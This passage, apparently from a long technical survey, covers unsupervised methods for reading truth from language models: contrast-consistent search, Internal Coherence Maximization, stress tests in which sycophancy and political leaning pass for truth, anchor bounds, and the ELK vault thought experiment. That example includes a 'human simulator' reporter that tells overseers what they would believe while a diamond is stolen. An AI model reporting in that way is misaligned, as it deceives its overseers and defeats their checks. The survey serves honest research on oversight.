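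Burns and colleagues set this problem aside in their evaluation. They scored each probe both ways round on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues did much the same. As Roger points out, this takes one bit of information from the test labels and means no probe can score below 50%. For a probe that guesses at random on 400 questions, the better of the two scores averages about 52%, so the choice of sign alone explains little of the high accuracy of Roger's untrained probes. The sign matters far more when a probe is put to use, because even a probe that separates true from false perfectly gets every answer wrong if we read it the wrong way round.

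Burns and colleagues describe a way to determine the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements, $a$ and $b$, in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so "$a$ and $b$" is false. The group that contains this conjunction is therefore the false group. The table shows why the reversed reading fails when $a$ is true and $b$ is false.

| | $a$ | $b$ | "$a$ and $b$" |
|---|---|---|---|
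| Truth | true | false | false |
| Exact opposite | false | true | true |

In the second row, a conjunction is true although one of its parts is false. This contradiction arises only if the two parts differ in truth value. If both are true, the exact opposite makes all three statements false, and if both are false, it makes all three true. Both results are consistent. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 workshop paper by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

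Logic alone would allow a model to be wrong about both parts of a conjunction. If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, a model could consistently take $a$ to be false, $b$ to be true and "$a$ and $b$" to be false. Conjunctions exclude the exact opposite of the truth only because a single probe reads all three statements, so reversing its direction flips the conjunction along with its parts. This benefit of the linear assumption requires that the model can evaluate conjunctions, and that their truth shows up along the same direction as the truth of simple claims.

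The conjunction check still determines only the probe's sign. Alice's opinions can obey the rules for "and" as well as the truth does, so a probe that tracks her opinions would also pass. The check would only keep us from confusing what Alice thinks is true with what she thinks is false. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own. They suspect that adding more consistency rules would not solve this problem. Burns hoped that there would be few enough truth-like features to list, so that a little more information could pick out the right one. With Roger's 20 directions, the list is longer than Burns hoped, and choosing from it may take a few trusted answers.

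### Why there might be a truth direction, and how far it carries

Burns and colleagues suggest that language models would represent truth because it is useful for predicting text. In particular, they expect a model that has just read false statements to predict more of them. A model that tracks whether a text has been accurate so far would then make better predictions. This reasoning doesn't clearly favour truth over similar features such as "what a careful writer would say", which would be almost as useful for prediction. It also doesn't explain why the feature should lie along a single direction.

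The experimental evidence for a shared direction is stronger. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon reviews and tested it on the other datasets, its accuracy averaged 71.8%, compared with 71.2% when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. Roger then trained one probe on all the datasets a model could solve and found that it did about as well as a separate probe for each. Roger concludes that CCS finds something the datasets have in common, though it remains unclear whether this is what the model believes.

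Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as a human life expectancy of 10 years. On UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prefix barely affected most of the other models. Correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than its false statements.

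Mallen and Belrose (2023) ran a cleaner test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, so each model's answers were wrong in a known way, though it could still answer correctly in other contexts. Simple probes on the middle layers, both supervised and unsupervised, recovered the correct answers even in the "Bob" contexts and on questions harder than those used to train the probes. This is some of the best evidence that a truth direction can survive when a model's output is wrong. But these errors came from fine-tuning on a keyword, and a model that misleads people for reasons of its own might represent truth differently.

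Other changes in the text reduce a probe's accuracy more. In Marks's experiments with LLaMA-2-13B, a probe trained on statements starting with "Alice:" also worked on statements starting with "Bob:", but one trained on plain statements did less well on negated ones. Roger found that adding irrelevant words after the answer made CCS much less accurate at GPT-J's last layer, while middle layers lost less accuracy. The last layer mainly predicts the next word, so it may discard information about whether the preceding statement was true.

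Marks connects failures of transfer to the XOR features. Let $a$ be truth and let $b$ be an unrelated property, such as negation, that is absent from all the training statements. On those statements, "exactly one of $a$ and $b$" always equals $a$, so the training data doesn't distinguish them and a probe learns a mixture of both directions. On test statements where $b$ is always present, the combination is the opposite of $a$.

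We can work out the damage in a simple case. Say that true and false statements differ by $\alpha$ along the truth direction and by $\beta$ along the direction of the combination, that the two directions are at right angles, and that the probe points along the overall difference between true and false training statements. In training, the probe's scores for true and false statements are then $\alpha^2 + \beta^2$ apart. In testing they are

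$$\alpha^2 - \beta^2$$

apart. If the two features are equally prominent, the gap vanishes and the probe is reduced to guessing. If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, the gap shrinks from $1.25\alpha^2$ to $0.75\alpha^2$, and the probe still works with less room for error. If the combination is more prominent than truth, the probe gives the wrong answers.

Whether a probe transfers therefore also depends on how prominent each feature is in the activations. In Marks's data, "Alice" and "not" were among the first three principal components, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. This could explain why probes often transfer well even though XOR features exist. Marks was not sure why basic features should be more prominent, and some combinations, such as the truth of a contrast pair, clearly need to be prominent too.

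All of these tests used questions that researchers could answer and models from 2023 or earlier, most of them far weaker than current systems. CCS requires that the model can work out whether a statement is true, and that it does so while reading the statement. Harder questions may not meet this condition, and Burns and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly when models meet it.

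## Letting the model's sense of what fits together break the tie

Contrast-consistent search uses a language model's activations but not its ability to predict text. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on that ability. It labels a set of claims "True" or "False" and, among the labelings that pass some logical checks, favors the one in which a pretrained model can best predict each label from all the others. Two labelings that do equally well on the logical checks can get different scores because the model's training on a large amount of text shapes its predictions about which claims tend to be true together.

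### How ICM scores a set of labels

Let $D$ be a set of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. To score one label, ICM puts all the other inputs and their labels into a prompt, adds $x_i$ at the end, and reads off the probability that the model gives to $y_i$ as the next word. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$P_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big),$$

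where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $D \setminus (x_i, y_i)$ for the rest of the set. The highest possible value is 0, which means that the model is certain of every label once it has seen the others. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\, P_\theta(D) - I(D),$$

where $I(D)$ counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$ and may lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels. The logical checks are simple. Two different answers to a question can't both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A.

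Mutual predictability replaces the confidence term. Both reward confident credences, but mutual predictability also depends on the content of the claims, so it can rank one consistent world above another.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
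4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them by cheating. Exactly one of statements 1 and 2 is true, and exactly one of 3 and 4, which leaves four consistent labelings. Suppose the model gives each label the following probability, given the other three labels.

| Labels of statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | Score with $\alpha = 50$ |
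|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.7 | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.4 | −183 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.4 | −183 |

The last two labelings score badly because they combine a favorable view of honesty with a favorable view of cheating, or the reverse.

### One step of the search

There are too many possible labelings to score them all, so ICM uses a search modelled on simulated annealing. Early on, this technique accepts some changes that lower the score so that it doesn't get stuck, and it accepts fewer of them over time.

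Suppose the current labels are those in the last row. The search picks statement 1 and finds the model's most probable label for it given the other three. "True" has probability 0.4, so the new label is "False". Statements 1 and 2 are now both labeled false, which breaks the rule. The search tries both consistent ways of labeling the pair and keeps the higher-scoring one, which labels statement 1 false and statement 2 true. The total score rises from −183 to −21, and the search accepts the change.

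If a change lowers the score by $\Delta$, the search accepts it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls to $10/(1 + 0.99 \ln n)$ at step $n$, but never below 0.01. This rule matters most when the search adds a new claim, since every added label contributes a negative term to the sum. Adding a label with probability 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 if the other labels' probabilities don't change. The search accepts it with probability 0.59 at the first step but only 0.05 at the hundredth. A label with probability 0.99 lowers the score by 0.5, so the search still accepts it with probability 0.76 at the hundredth step. The search therefore tends to label the claims that are easy for the model first, and can use them as context for harder ones.

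Wen and colleagues start the search with about eight randomly labeled examples. When they started with every example labeled, the search often got stuck with bad labels, and when they started with none, the model had too little context to understand the task. The search can change a claim's label later, so early mistakes need not last. On TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, starting from eight wrong labels reduced final accuracy only moderately.

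### Identical labels and reversed labels

A model given a long list of claims all marked "True" will predict "True" for the next one, whatever the claim. Giving every claim the same label therefore scores close to the maximum on mutual predictability without using any knowledge. The logical checks are meant to prevent this. On Alpaca, a set of paired responses to user requests, each comparison appears in both orders, so identical labels contradict each other in every pair. When Wen and colleagues removed the check, the search almost always collapsed into identical labels on Alpaca, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA. The rule that two different answers can't both be true is a weaker check, because it allows every answer to be false.

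Reversing every label in a set of comparisons breaks no rule, and contrast-consistent search likewise can't distinguish the truth from its exact opposite. The wording of ICM's prompt helps, because each claim ends with "I think this Claim is" and then a label. The model has learned from human writing what people call true and what they call harmless, so the first row of the table fits what it has learned better than the second. If the labels were two nonsense words, the first two rows would tie.

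These words bring in the judgments of the people who wrote the training text, which the logical checks don't supply. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested how much label words matter when a language model learns to detect illicit promotions from examples in its prompt. Labels whose meaning fitted the task generally worked best, and meaningless or inverted ones did worse, although in one comparison the difference disappeared. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the method by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, notes that ICM gives limited control over a model's behavior and still needs a human to describe the task.

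Mutual predictability can also give two labelings the same score when the model considers one far more likely. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.99 to two claims both being true and 0.01 to both being false. Given either label, it can predict the other with certainty, so "both true" and "both false" each score 0. The score measures how well the labels support each other, not how plausible they are together. Scoring each labeling by its overall probability would break the tie, with 0.99 for "both true" and 0.01 for "both false".

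Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyze a method that uses this joint probability. They argue that the supervision in such methods comes from the pretrained model, which acts as a prior, or starting estimate, of which sets of answers are likely. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy that is best when this prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. The theorem assumes some correct labels are available, and they offer a conjecture for training without any.

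### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three standard tasks. The model had to judge whether answers to questions that invite misconceptions are correct (TruthfulQA), whether solutions to school maths problems are correct (GSM8K verification), and which of two responses is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The researchers used about 2,000 to 2,600 unlabeled training examples per task, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter one for the others. Before any training or examples, the models scored near chance on GSM8K and Alpaca and about 60% on TruthfulQA.

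The table gives the accuracy that Llama models reached with labels from three sources, and the accuracy of the best probe that contrast-consistent search (CCS) found. The reference labels come from human annotators for Alpaca, one per example, and from the answer key for the other tasks.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Best CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
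| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% | not tested |

The CCS figures are optimistic, because Wen and colleagues chose the best layer and the better of the two signs for each task. ICM beat the human labels on Alpaca, but the correct answer there is the majority vote of four people, so the model learned to agree with the majority better than a single annotator does. The gender result is more interesting for superhuman tasks, because human judges did little better than guessing on the blog posts and the answer key doesn't depend on human opinion.

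In a larger test with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM labeled 5,000 pairs of responses. Wen and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. On average, the assistant trained on these scores matched one trained on production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. The reward model trained on human labels reached 66% on two hard sets where most of the others were near chance.

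Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM should fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, and generated pairs in which only one poem did. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, since a language model's notion of good poetry doesn't include this preference.

### Which parts of ICM do the work

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tried to reproduce these results with simpler methods on the same datasets. Putting randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53–93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example came within a percentage point of correctly labeled ones. Much of the improvement therefore comes from showing the model what the task looks like.

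They then had the model label examples, used those labels as the examples for the next round, and repeated the process. Between rounds, they made the labels consistent by accepting the model's most confident answer to each question and marking the answers that contradicted it as false. This recovered 83–100% of the gap with prompting alone, and 91–99% when they trained each model on its own labels.

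None of these methods searches for the labels with the highest mutual predictability. But each new label still depends on the earlier ones, which tends to make the labels predict each other, as Shrivastava and colleagues note. The result therefore casts more doubt on the need for ICM's compute-heavy search than on the idea behind it. It also makes the logical checks appear more important than Wen and colleagues thought. They attributed their success to mutual predictability and thought the checks mostly prevented collapse. In the replication, making the model's first answers consistent and training on them nearly matched training on correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, though not on TruthfulQA. That method is close to sharpening a model whose initial leanings are usually right.

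Other findings of the replication are less favorable:

- **TruthfulQA.** The consistency check used the answer key. Two answers to a question had to get the same label exactly when their true labels matched. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all false. A model that is sure about London then gets the other three right for free. Some of ICM's 90.9% may come from this leak.
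- **Stability.** With the official code and the original settings, the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labeled 256 examples. On the gender task it reached about 65% and fell to about 60%. Without correct labels, nobody would know when to stop the search.
- **Cost.** Each step has to rescore every label in the set, so the cost grows with the square of the number of examples. Labeling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end graphics processors, and the simpler method labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.
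- **Scale.** With about 30,000 training examples, correct labels improved accuracy by about ten points. The simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size.

The last result suggests that large sets of correct labels teach a model something new, which labels from the model itself can't do.

The strongest evidence for mutual predictability comes from comparing labels of equal accuracy. Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with randomly altered ones that contained as many errors, and the altered labels worked worse as examples. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, repeated this with survey questions, where the task was to predict the views of a country or a political group. Equally accurate but less coherent labels scored about eight points lower on both sets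 of questions, and on one set they did no better than giving the model no examples.

The comparison shows that ICM's errors harm learning less than random errors do. Random errors obscure the rule that a model should learn from the examples, while ICM's errors follow some rule that the model already has. A rule such as "say what most people believe" would also give coherent labels with systematic errors, so the comparison can't show that ICM has found the truth.

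### The assumption behind ICM

Write $D^*$ for the labeling that matches the concept we want, such as factual correctness. ICM's scoring function points to this labeling if

$$P_\theta(D^*) > P_\theta(D')$$

for every other labeling $D'$ that passes the logical checks. In other words, the wanted concept must be the most salient one that fits the data, where salience now means how well the model can predict the labels from one another. The search must also find the best labeling.

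Taken literally, the condition fails whenever a model firmly believes something false, because the wrong label is then easier to predict than the right one. In practice, a weaker version is enough, in which the highest-scoring labeling agrees with the truth on most questions and its errors don't matter much. Checking either version requires knowing $D^*$.

The survey experiments show that many sets of answers other than the true one may be coherent. Mahbub and colleagues ran ICM on the same kinds of questions with different groups named in the prompt, and got labels that fitted most of the groups. With these labels as examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted the views of Democrats, Republicans and independents with 81.9% accuracy on average, against 81.0% with examples from the surveys themselves. The labels gave no significant gain over a prompt without examples for Nigeria, Russia or political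 independents, and did worse than that prompt for Brazil. The model still had a coherent set of opinions available for most groups, and one of these sets could be easier to predict than the facts even when the prompt names no group.

The same problem affects moral questions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used ICM to label moral judgments. On everyday morality, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 67% to 96% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On questions about which outcome is more pleasant, the gains were only 8 and 11 points, to 60% in both cases. The correct answers in this test are the judgments of English-speaking annotators from the United States, Canada and Britain. High accuracy therefore shows that ICM recovers a view common in the training text, but not whether a different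 view would be better.

### Stress tests with rival features

Canavan and colleagues tested the assumption on pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They built datasets where another feature competes with truth, where nearly all examples have the same label, or where some questions have no correct answer. They then compared prompting methods with probes on the model's activations. They used the repeated labeling from the replication instead of ICM, which gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute, so their conclusions apply to ICM only as far as the two methods behave alike.

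In the first experiments, the model saw a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K maths problem and had to pick the correct one. The researchers added a feature unrelated to correctness to one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution (sycophancy) | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Changed by less than 5 points |
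| Past or future tense instead of present | Changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This fits the earlier experiments in which probes picked up the opinion of a character called Alice, and extends the finding to prompting methods. But unlike punctuation or tense, a professor's opinion is normally evidence about the right answer, so a model that relies on it isn't simply responding to salience.

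The political test avoids artificial additions. Canavan and colleagues used LIAR, a set of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness. Even when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched political leaning better for every method except a group that combines many probes from principal component analysis (PCA).

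A third dataset consisted of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as explicitness. The exception was the repeated labeling method, which had failed on LIAR, so a method's performance on one dataset did not predict its performance on the other.

### Rare cases and questions without answers

Developers would often want to use these methods to find rare failures, so *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also tests different mixes of labels in the training set. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. One dataset contained sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software.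 When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no label-free method exceeded 0.75. Many did badly even with equal numbers of safe and malicious examples, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to salient features such as answer length.

On maths, CCS and PCA got worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected, since normalization should then remove the information about truth. But when all the solutions were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with a balanced set, even though normalization should remove that information in this case too.

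To test questions without answers, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political claims about what people or governments ought to do. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. They measured this by the share of the total variation in scores that comes from variation within the maths scores:

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

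where $G$ and $P$ are the scores on maths and politics and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. The share is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 100% if the political scores all sit at the average maths score. Every method without access to the correct labels stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the two averages are equal, 60% means that the variance of the maths scores is only one and a half times that of the political ones.

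CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics, while the repeated labeling method treated political claims as facts and marked all the liberal answers as correct. We should expect the second result from an objective that rewards labels for predicting one another. Liberal positions on different issues go together in the training text, so they form a coherent labeling, and the score has no option for "no correct answer".

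### Easy tasks, ensembles and mixtures

One way Canavan and colleagues tried to make the methods more robust was easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on an easy task with known answers, here which of two numbers is larger, and applies it to the hard task. The probe isn't trained on the hard task's data, so the mix of labels there can't affect it. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the malicious commands, the only result above 0.75 with the unbalanced training sets. With the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced training data. On LIAR, the easy-to-hard method also followed political leaning. The next section considers why easy labels may not separate truth from human opinion.

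Other variants combine the CCS objective with training on the easy task, or average the scores of 128 or 256 probes. Some ensembles give each probe a positive or negative weight depending on whether it agrees with the majority so far. Others give more weight to probes that do well on the easy task. An ensemble of PCA probes avoided political leaning on LIAR, but ensembles did not help on the news comments. When the researchers mixed maths with politics, a PCA ensemble weighted by the easy task was less accurate on the maths than the best methods. No method worked reliably across the tests.

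Ensembles are meant to help when the truth may be one of several salient features but not the most salient one. Someone still has to choose how to combine the probes. Majority weighting favors whatever most of the probes have in common, which will be political leaning if most of them track it. Grouping similar activations before normalizing them, a separate attempted fix, did not noticeably help CCS or PCA with the professor's opinion.

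These tests did not include methods that fine-tune the model on its own labels, and the researchers consider the mixture of maths and politics unrealistic. They also used the correct answers to choose the sign of each unsupervised probe. The models are old and small by current standards, and a stronger model might represent either factual correctness or what people want to hear more prominently.

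Mahbub and colleagues (June 2026) offer a partial remedy. They used ICM's score to identify the labels that are hardest for the model to predict from the rest, and asked for human labels on those questions. For groups that the training text covers poorly, this worked better than the same number of human labels on arbitrary questions. With this method, people label the questions where the model's beliefs are incomplete or contradictory. But a misconception that fits well with the model's other beliefs would be easy to predict, so it would be among the last things people checked.

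## A few trusted answers as anchors

An anchor is a proposition whose truth value comes from outside the model and stays fixed during training. In the weather example, somebody could step outside and report that it is warm. Training would then add a penalty for departing from the report, such as the weighted Brier score $\mu(q_i - t_i)^2$, where $t_i$ is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mu$ sets the anchor's weight. This penalty depends on the actual world, unlike the penalties for incoherence and indecision.

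### Which worlds an anchor removes

Suppose a coherent list gives an anchored proposition a credence of 1. The list is a weighted average of consistent worlds, and each world has a 0 or a 1 for that proposition. An average of 0s and 1s equals 1 only if every world with positive weight has a 1, so the list is an average of worlds that match the anchor. The same reasoning applies to a proposition anchored as false, with a credence of 0. The coherent lists that match an anchor are therefore the convex hull of the worlds that match it. They form a face of the coherent set, such as a corner, an edge or a whole side.

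These are some of the faces of the tetrahedron that Hess and Levine describe for "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy":

| Anchor | Worlds left | Face |
|---|---|---|
| "Warm and rainy" is true | 1 | A corner |
| "Warm" is true | 2 | An edge |
| "Warm and rainy" is false | 3 | A triangle |

If "warm" is true, then $W = 1$ and the inequality $W + R \le 1 + B$ becomes $R \le B$. Every coherent list also has $B \le R$, so $R = B$. The anchor leaves one credence undetermined instead of two.

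The earlier proof about sharpening also applies to each face. With the anchor penalty included, the lists that minimise the objective are the consistent worlds that agree with the anchor, and they all score zero. For example, if the anchor is that the day is warm, a warm, rainy day and a warm, dry day tie exactly.

An anchor can still change answers that logic leaves open, because the model's other credences are now conditional on the anchor. In the weather example, the corrected credences were about 0.567 for warm, 0.667 for rainy and 0.233 for both, and cold and rainy was the most probable world. Given that it is warm, the probability of rain is 0.233/0.567, or about 0.41. Sharpening the distribution over the remaining worlds now leads to warm and dry, so the anchor has changed the model's answer about rain from yes to no. This is an improvement only if the model is right about how warmth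 and rain are related.

### Anchors and logical links

Through logic alone, an anchor constrains only the propositions linked to it. If $m$ questions have no logical connection, there are $2^m$ consistent worlds, and each anchor halves the number. Five anchors on 20 such questions leave 32,768 worlds. On average, these worlds get 12.5 answers right, counting the five anchors and half of the other 15. Settling all $m$ questions takes $m$ anchors, one for each question.

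Links between questions reduce the number of trusted answers we need, but how much depends on which answers we choose as anchors. Ten mountains of different heights have 3,628,800 possible orders and 45 pairs to compare. In the worst case, each comparison leaves at least half of the remaining orders possible. Since $2^{21}$ is only 2,097,152, no method can guarantee the full order from 21 comparisons. The best method guarantees it with 22, choosing each comparison based on the earlier answers.

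Random anchors do much worse. Swapping two mountains that are next to each other in the true order changes only the comparison between those two, so the anchors must include all nine comparisons between neighbours to single out the true order. A random set of 40 of the 45 comparisons includes all nine only about 31% of the time.

### Choosing from a limited list of candidates

A few anchors can settle many unrelated questions if we also assume that the answers all come from one of a limited number of features inside the model. One feature might represent what is true, and another what Alice thinks. Each feature determines an answer to every question, so a single wrong answer on an anchor rules out the whole feature.

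Suppose there are $K$ candidates, truth among them, and each rival errs on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of questions. A rival agrees with a randomly chosen anchor with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and with $k$ independently chosen anchors with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. The chance that at least one rival survives is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, so

$$P(\text{a rival survives}) \le K(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

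To keep this risk below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, an error share of 0.1 and a risk of 5%, the numerator is $\ln 20{,}000 \approx 9.903$ and the denominator is about 0.1054. Their ratio is just under 94, so 94 anchors are enough. The table gives the number of anchors for other cases at the same 5% risk.

| Candidates | Rivals err on at least 50% | At least 10% | At least 1% |
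|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 57 | 597 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 94 | 986 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 160 | 1,673 |

Multiplying the number of candidates by a thousand adds only 66 anchors in the middle column, because the number of anchors grows with the logarithm of $K$. Rivals that make a tenth as many errors require about ten times as many anchors. The formula doesn't depend on how many questions the chosen feature will later answer. If the only rival is the exact opposite of the truth, one anchor is enough, because that rival gets every question wrong.

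We don't need to know in advance how accurate the rivals are. If we start with 1,000 of them and keep only those that match 94 correct anchors, there is at most a 5% chance that any we keep is wrong on 10% or more of the questions. This holds only for the kind of questions the anchors came from. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, Alice answered wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. If companies make up 10% of the questions, 29 random anchors have a 95% chance of revealing her errors, but anchors that include no company questions will never reveal them, however many we use.

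### How many truth-like features a model has

Collin Burns, lead author of the paper that introduced contrast-consistent search, argued that the list of candidate features would be short. Working out whether a statement is true and whether people would believe it helps a model predict text, but working out whether Bill Gates would believe it helps little unless the prompt mentions him. Burns thought a search could find one consistent feature, then look for another that is uncorrelated with it, and repeat this until it had listed them all. He usually imagined that picking the right one would then take one to three bits, which means choosing among two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, didn't seem very different to him.

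The bound supports him on the last point. At an error share of 0.1, eight candidates need 49 anchors and 1,024 need 95.

The assumed length of the list is harder to defend. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a model will represent many people's beliefs, and that more sophisticated searches will still mistake some of these for the model's own knowledge. A new prompt can also introduce a speaker who was absent during the search.

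The list could have $2^d$ entries if a model stored each of $d$ facts in its own dimension, with +1 for the statement and −1 for its negation. Any choice of +1 or −1 for every dimension would then be a direction that gives a claim and its negation opposite answers. With the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J, excluding all rivals that err on a tenth of the facts would take about 27,000 anchors by the same bound. Real models probably don't store facts this way, but a model might store groups of beliefs separately, such as those about climate and those about immigration. Combining the groups differently would also produce many consistent speakers.

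Very accurate rivals are a bigger problem than numerous ones. A capable model could simulate an agent that shares all its beliefs except on one question, for instance to work out what would follow if its own answer were wrong. Randomly chosen anchors will almost certainly miss that question, and only an anchor on it rules out this rival.

### A reporter of what people would believe

People can supply anchors only for questions they can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which a rival set of answers is wrong only on questions people can't check.

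An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery that people can't follow in detail. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after a series of actions. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken the diamond. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

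Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what is there. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and predicted video alone, and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers and have the same training loss on every case that people judge correctly. They differ when a plan fools people into thinking the diamond is safe, because the human simulator then reports that it is safe.

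The elimination bound can't help here, because a human simulator gets every anchor right. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the bound stays at $K$ no matter how large $k$ is.

Mistakes in the anchors make things worse. If people get 1% of the anchors wrong, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and passes every time, while the direct translator passes all 94 anchors with probability only $0.99^{94}$, or 39%. Discarding every candidate that fails an anchor would then carry a 61% chance of removing the direct translator and keeping the simulator. Allowing a few failures keeps the direct translator but never removes the simulator.

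Christiano and colleagues first tried to find better anchors. A person could operate the vault, deliberately tamper with the camera, and label the result, so that the training set would include cases that fool an observer. But a reporter could fit these labels by simulating a more thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would still fail on tricks that rely on physics no human understands. Using AI assistants to improve human understanding only postpones the problem, because the reporter can then simulate the best-informed human available.

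When both reporters fit the anchors equally well, a penalty on complexity might favour the translator for a small predictor but the human simulator for a large one. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only needs something like a dictionary. But the dictionary may have to grow as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, and the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If so, the simulator eventually becomes the simpler of the two.

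One proposal is to check whether the reporter's answers are coherent across cases. If camera tampering is obvious in one situation and invisible in a nearly identical one, a human simulator reports it only in the first, and an inspector who sees both answers might notice the inconsistency. Checks on randomly chosen groups of cases would force a dishonest reporter to consider a huge number of other situations before each answer, so answering honestly might be easiest. The counterexample is a reporter that does this extra work and keeps its false answers consistent.

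The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, published after its thought experiment, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits what people can observe. Geometrically, it would pick a random corner of the face that the anchors leave. Its answers would be specific, varied and consistent, but not informed by what the predictor represents about the diamond.

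These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. If truth lies along a single direction in the activations, reading it off may be much simpler than simulating a person, and a few anchors could be enough. The experiments on easy-to-hard generalization give mixed evidence, since probes that Canavan and colleagues trained on an easy task followed political leaning on one of the harder tasks.

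Burns proposed a way, without labels, to tell the model's beliefs from its predictions of human opinion. On questions too hard for people, a feature for what a person would say should be close to 0.5, while the feature for the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 1. This could work where people know they don't know the answer. In the vault example, though, a person sees a diamond on the screen and is confidently wrong, so both features are close to 0 or 1 and the test can't separate them.

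### Anchors that are sometimes wrong

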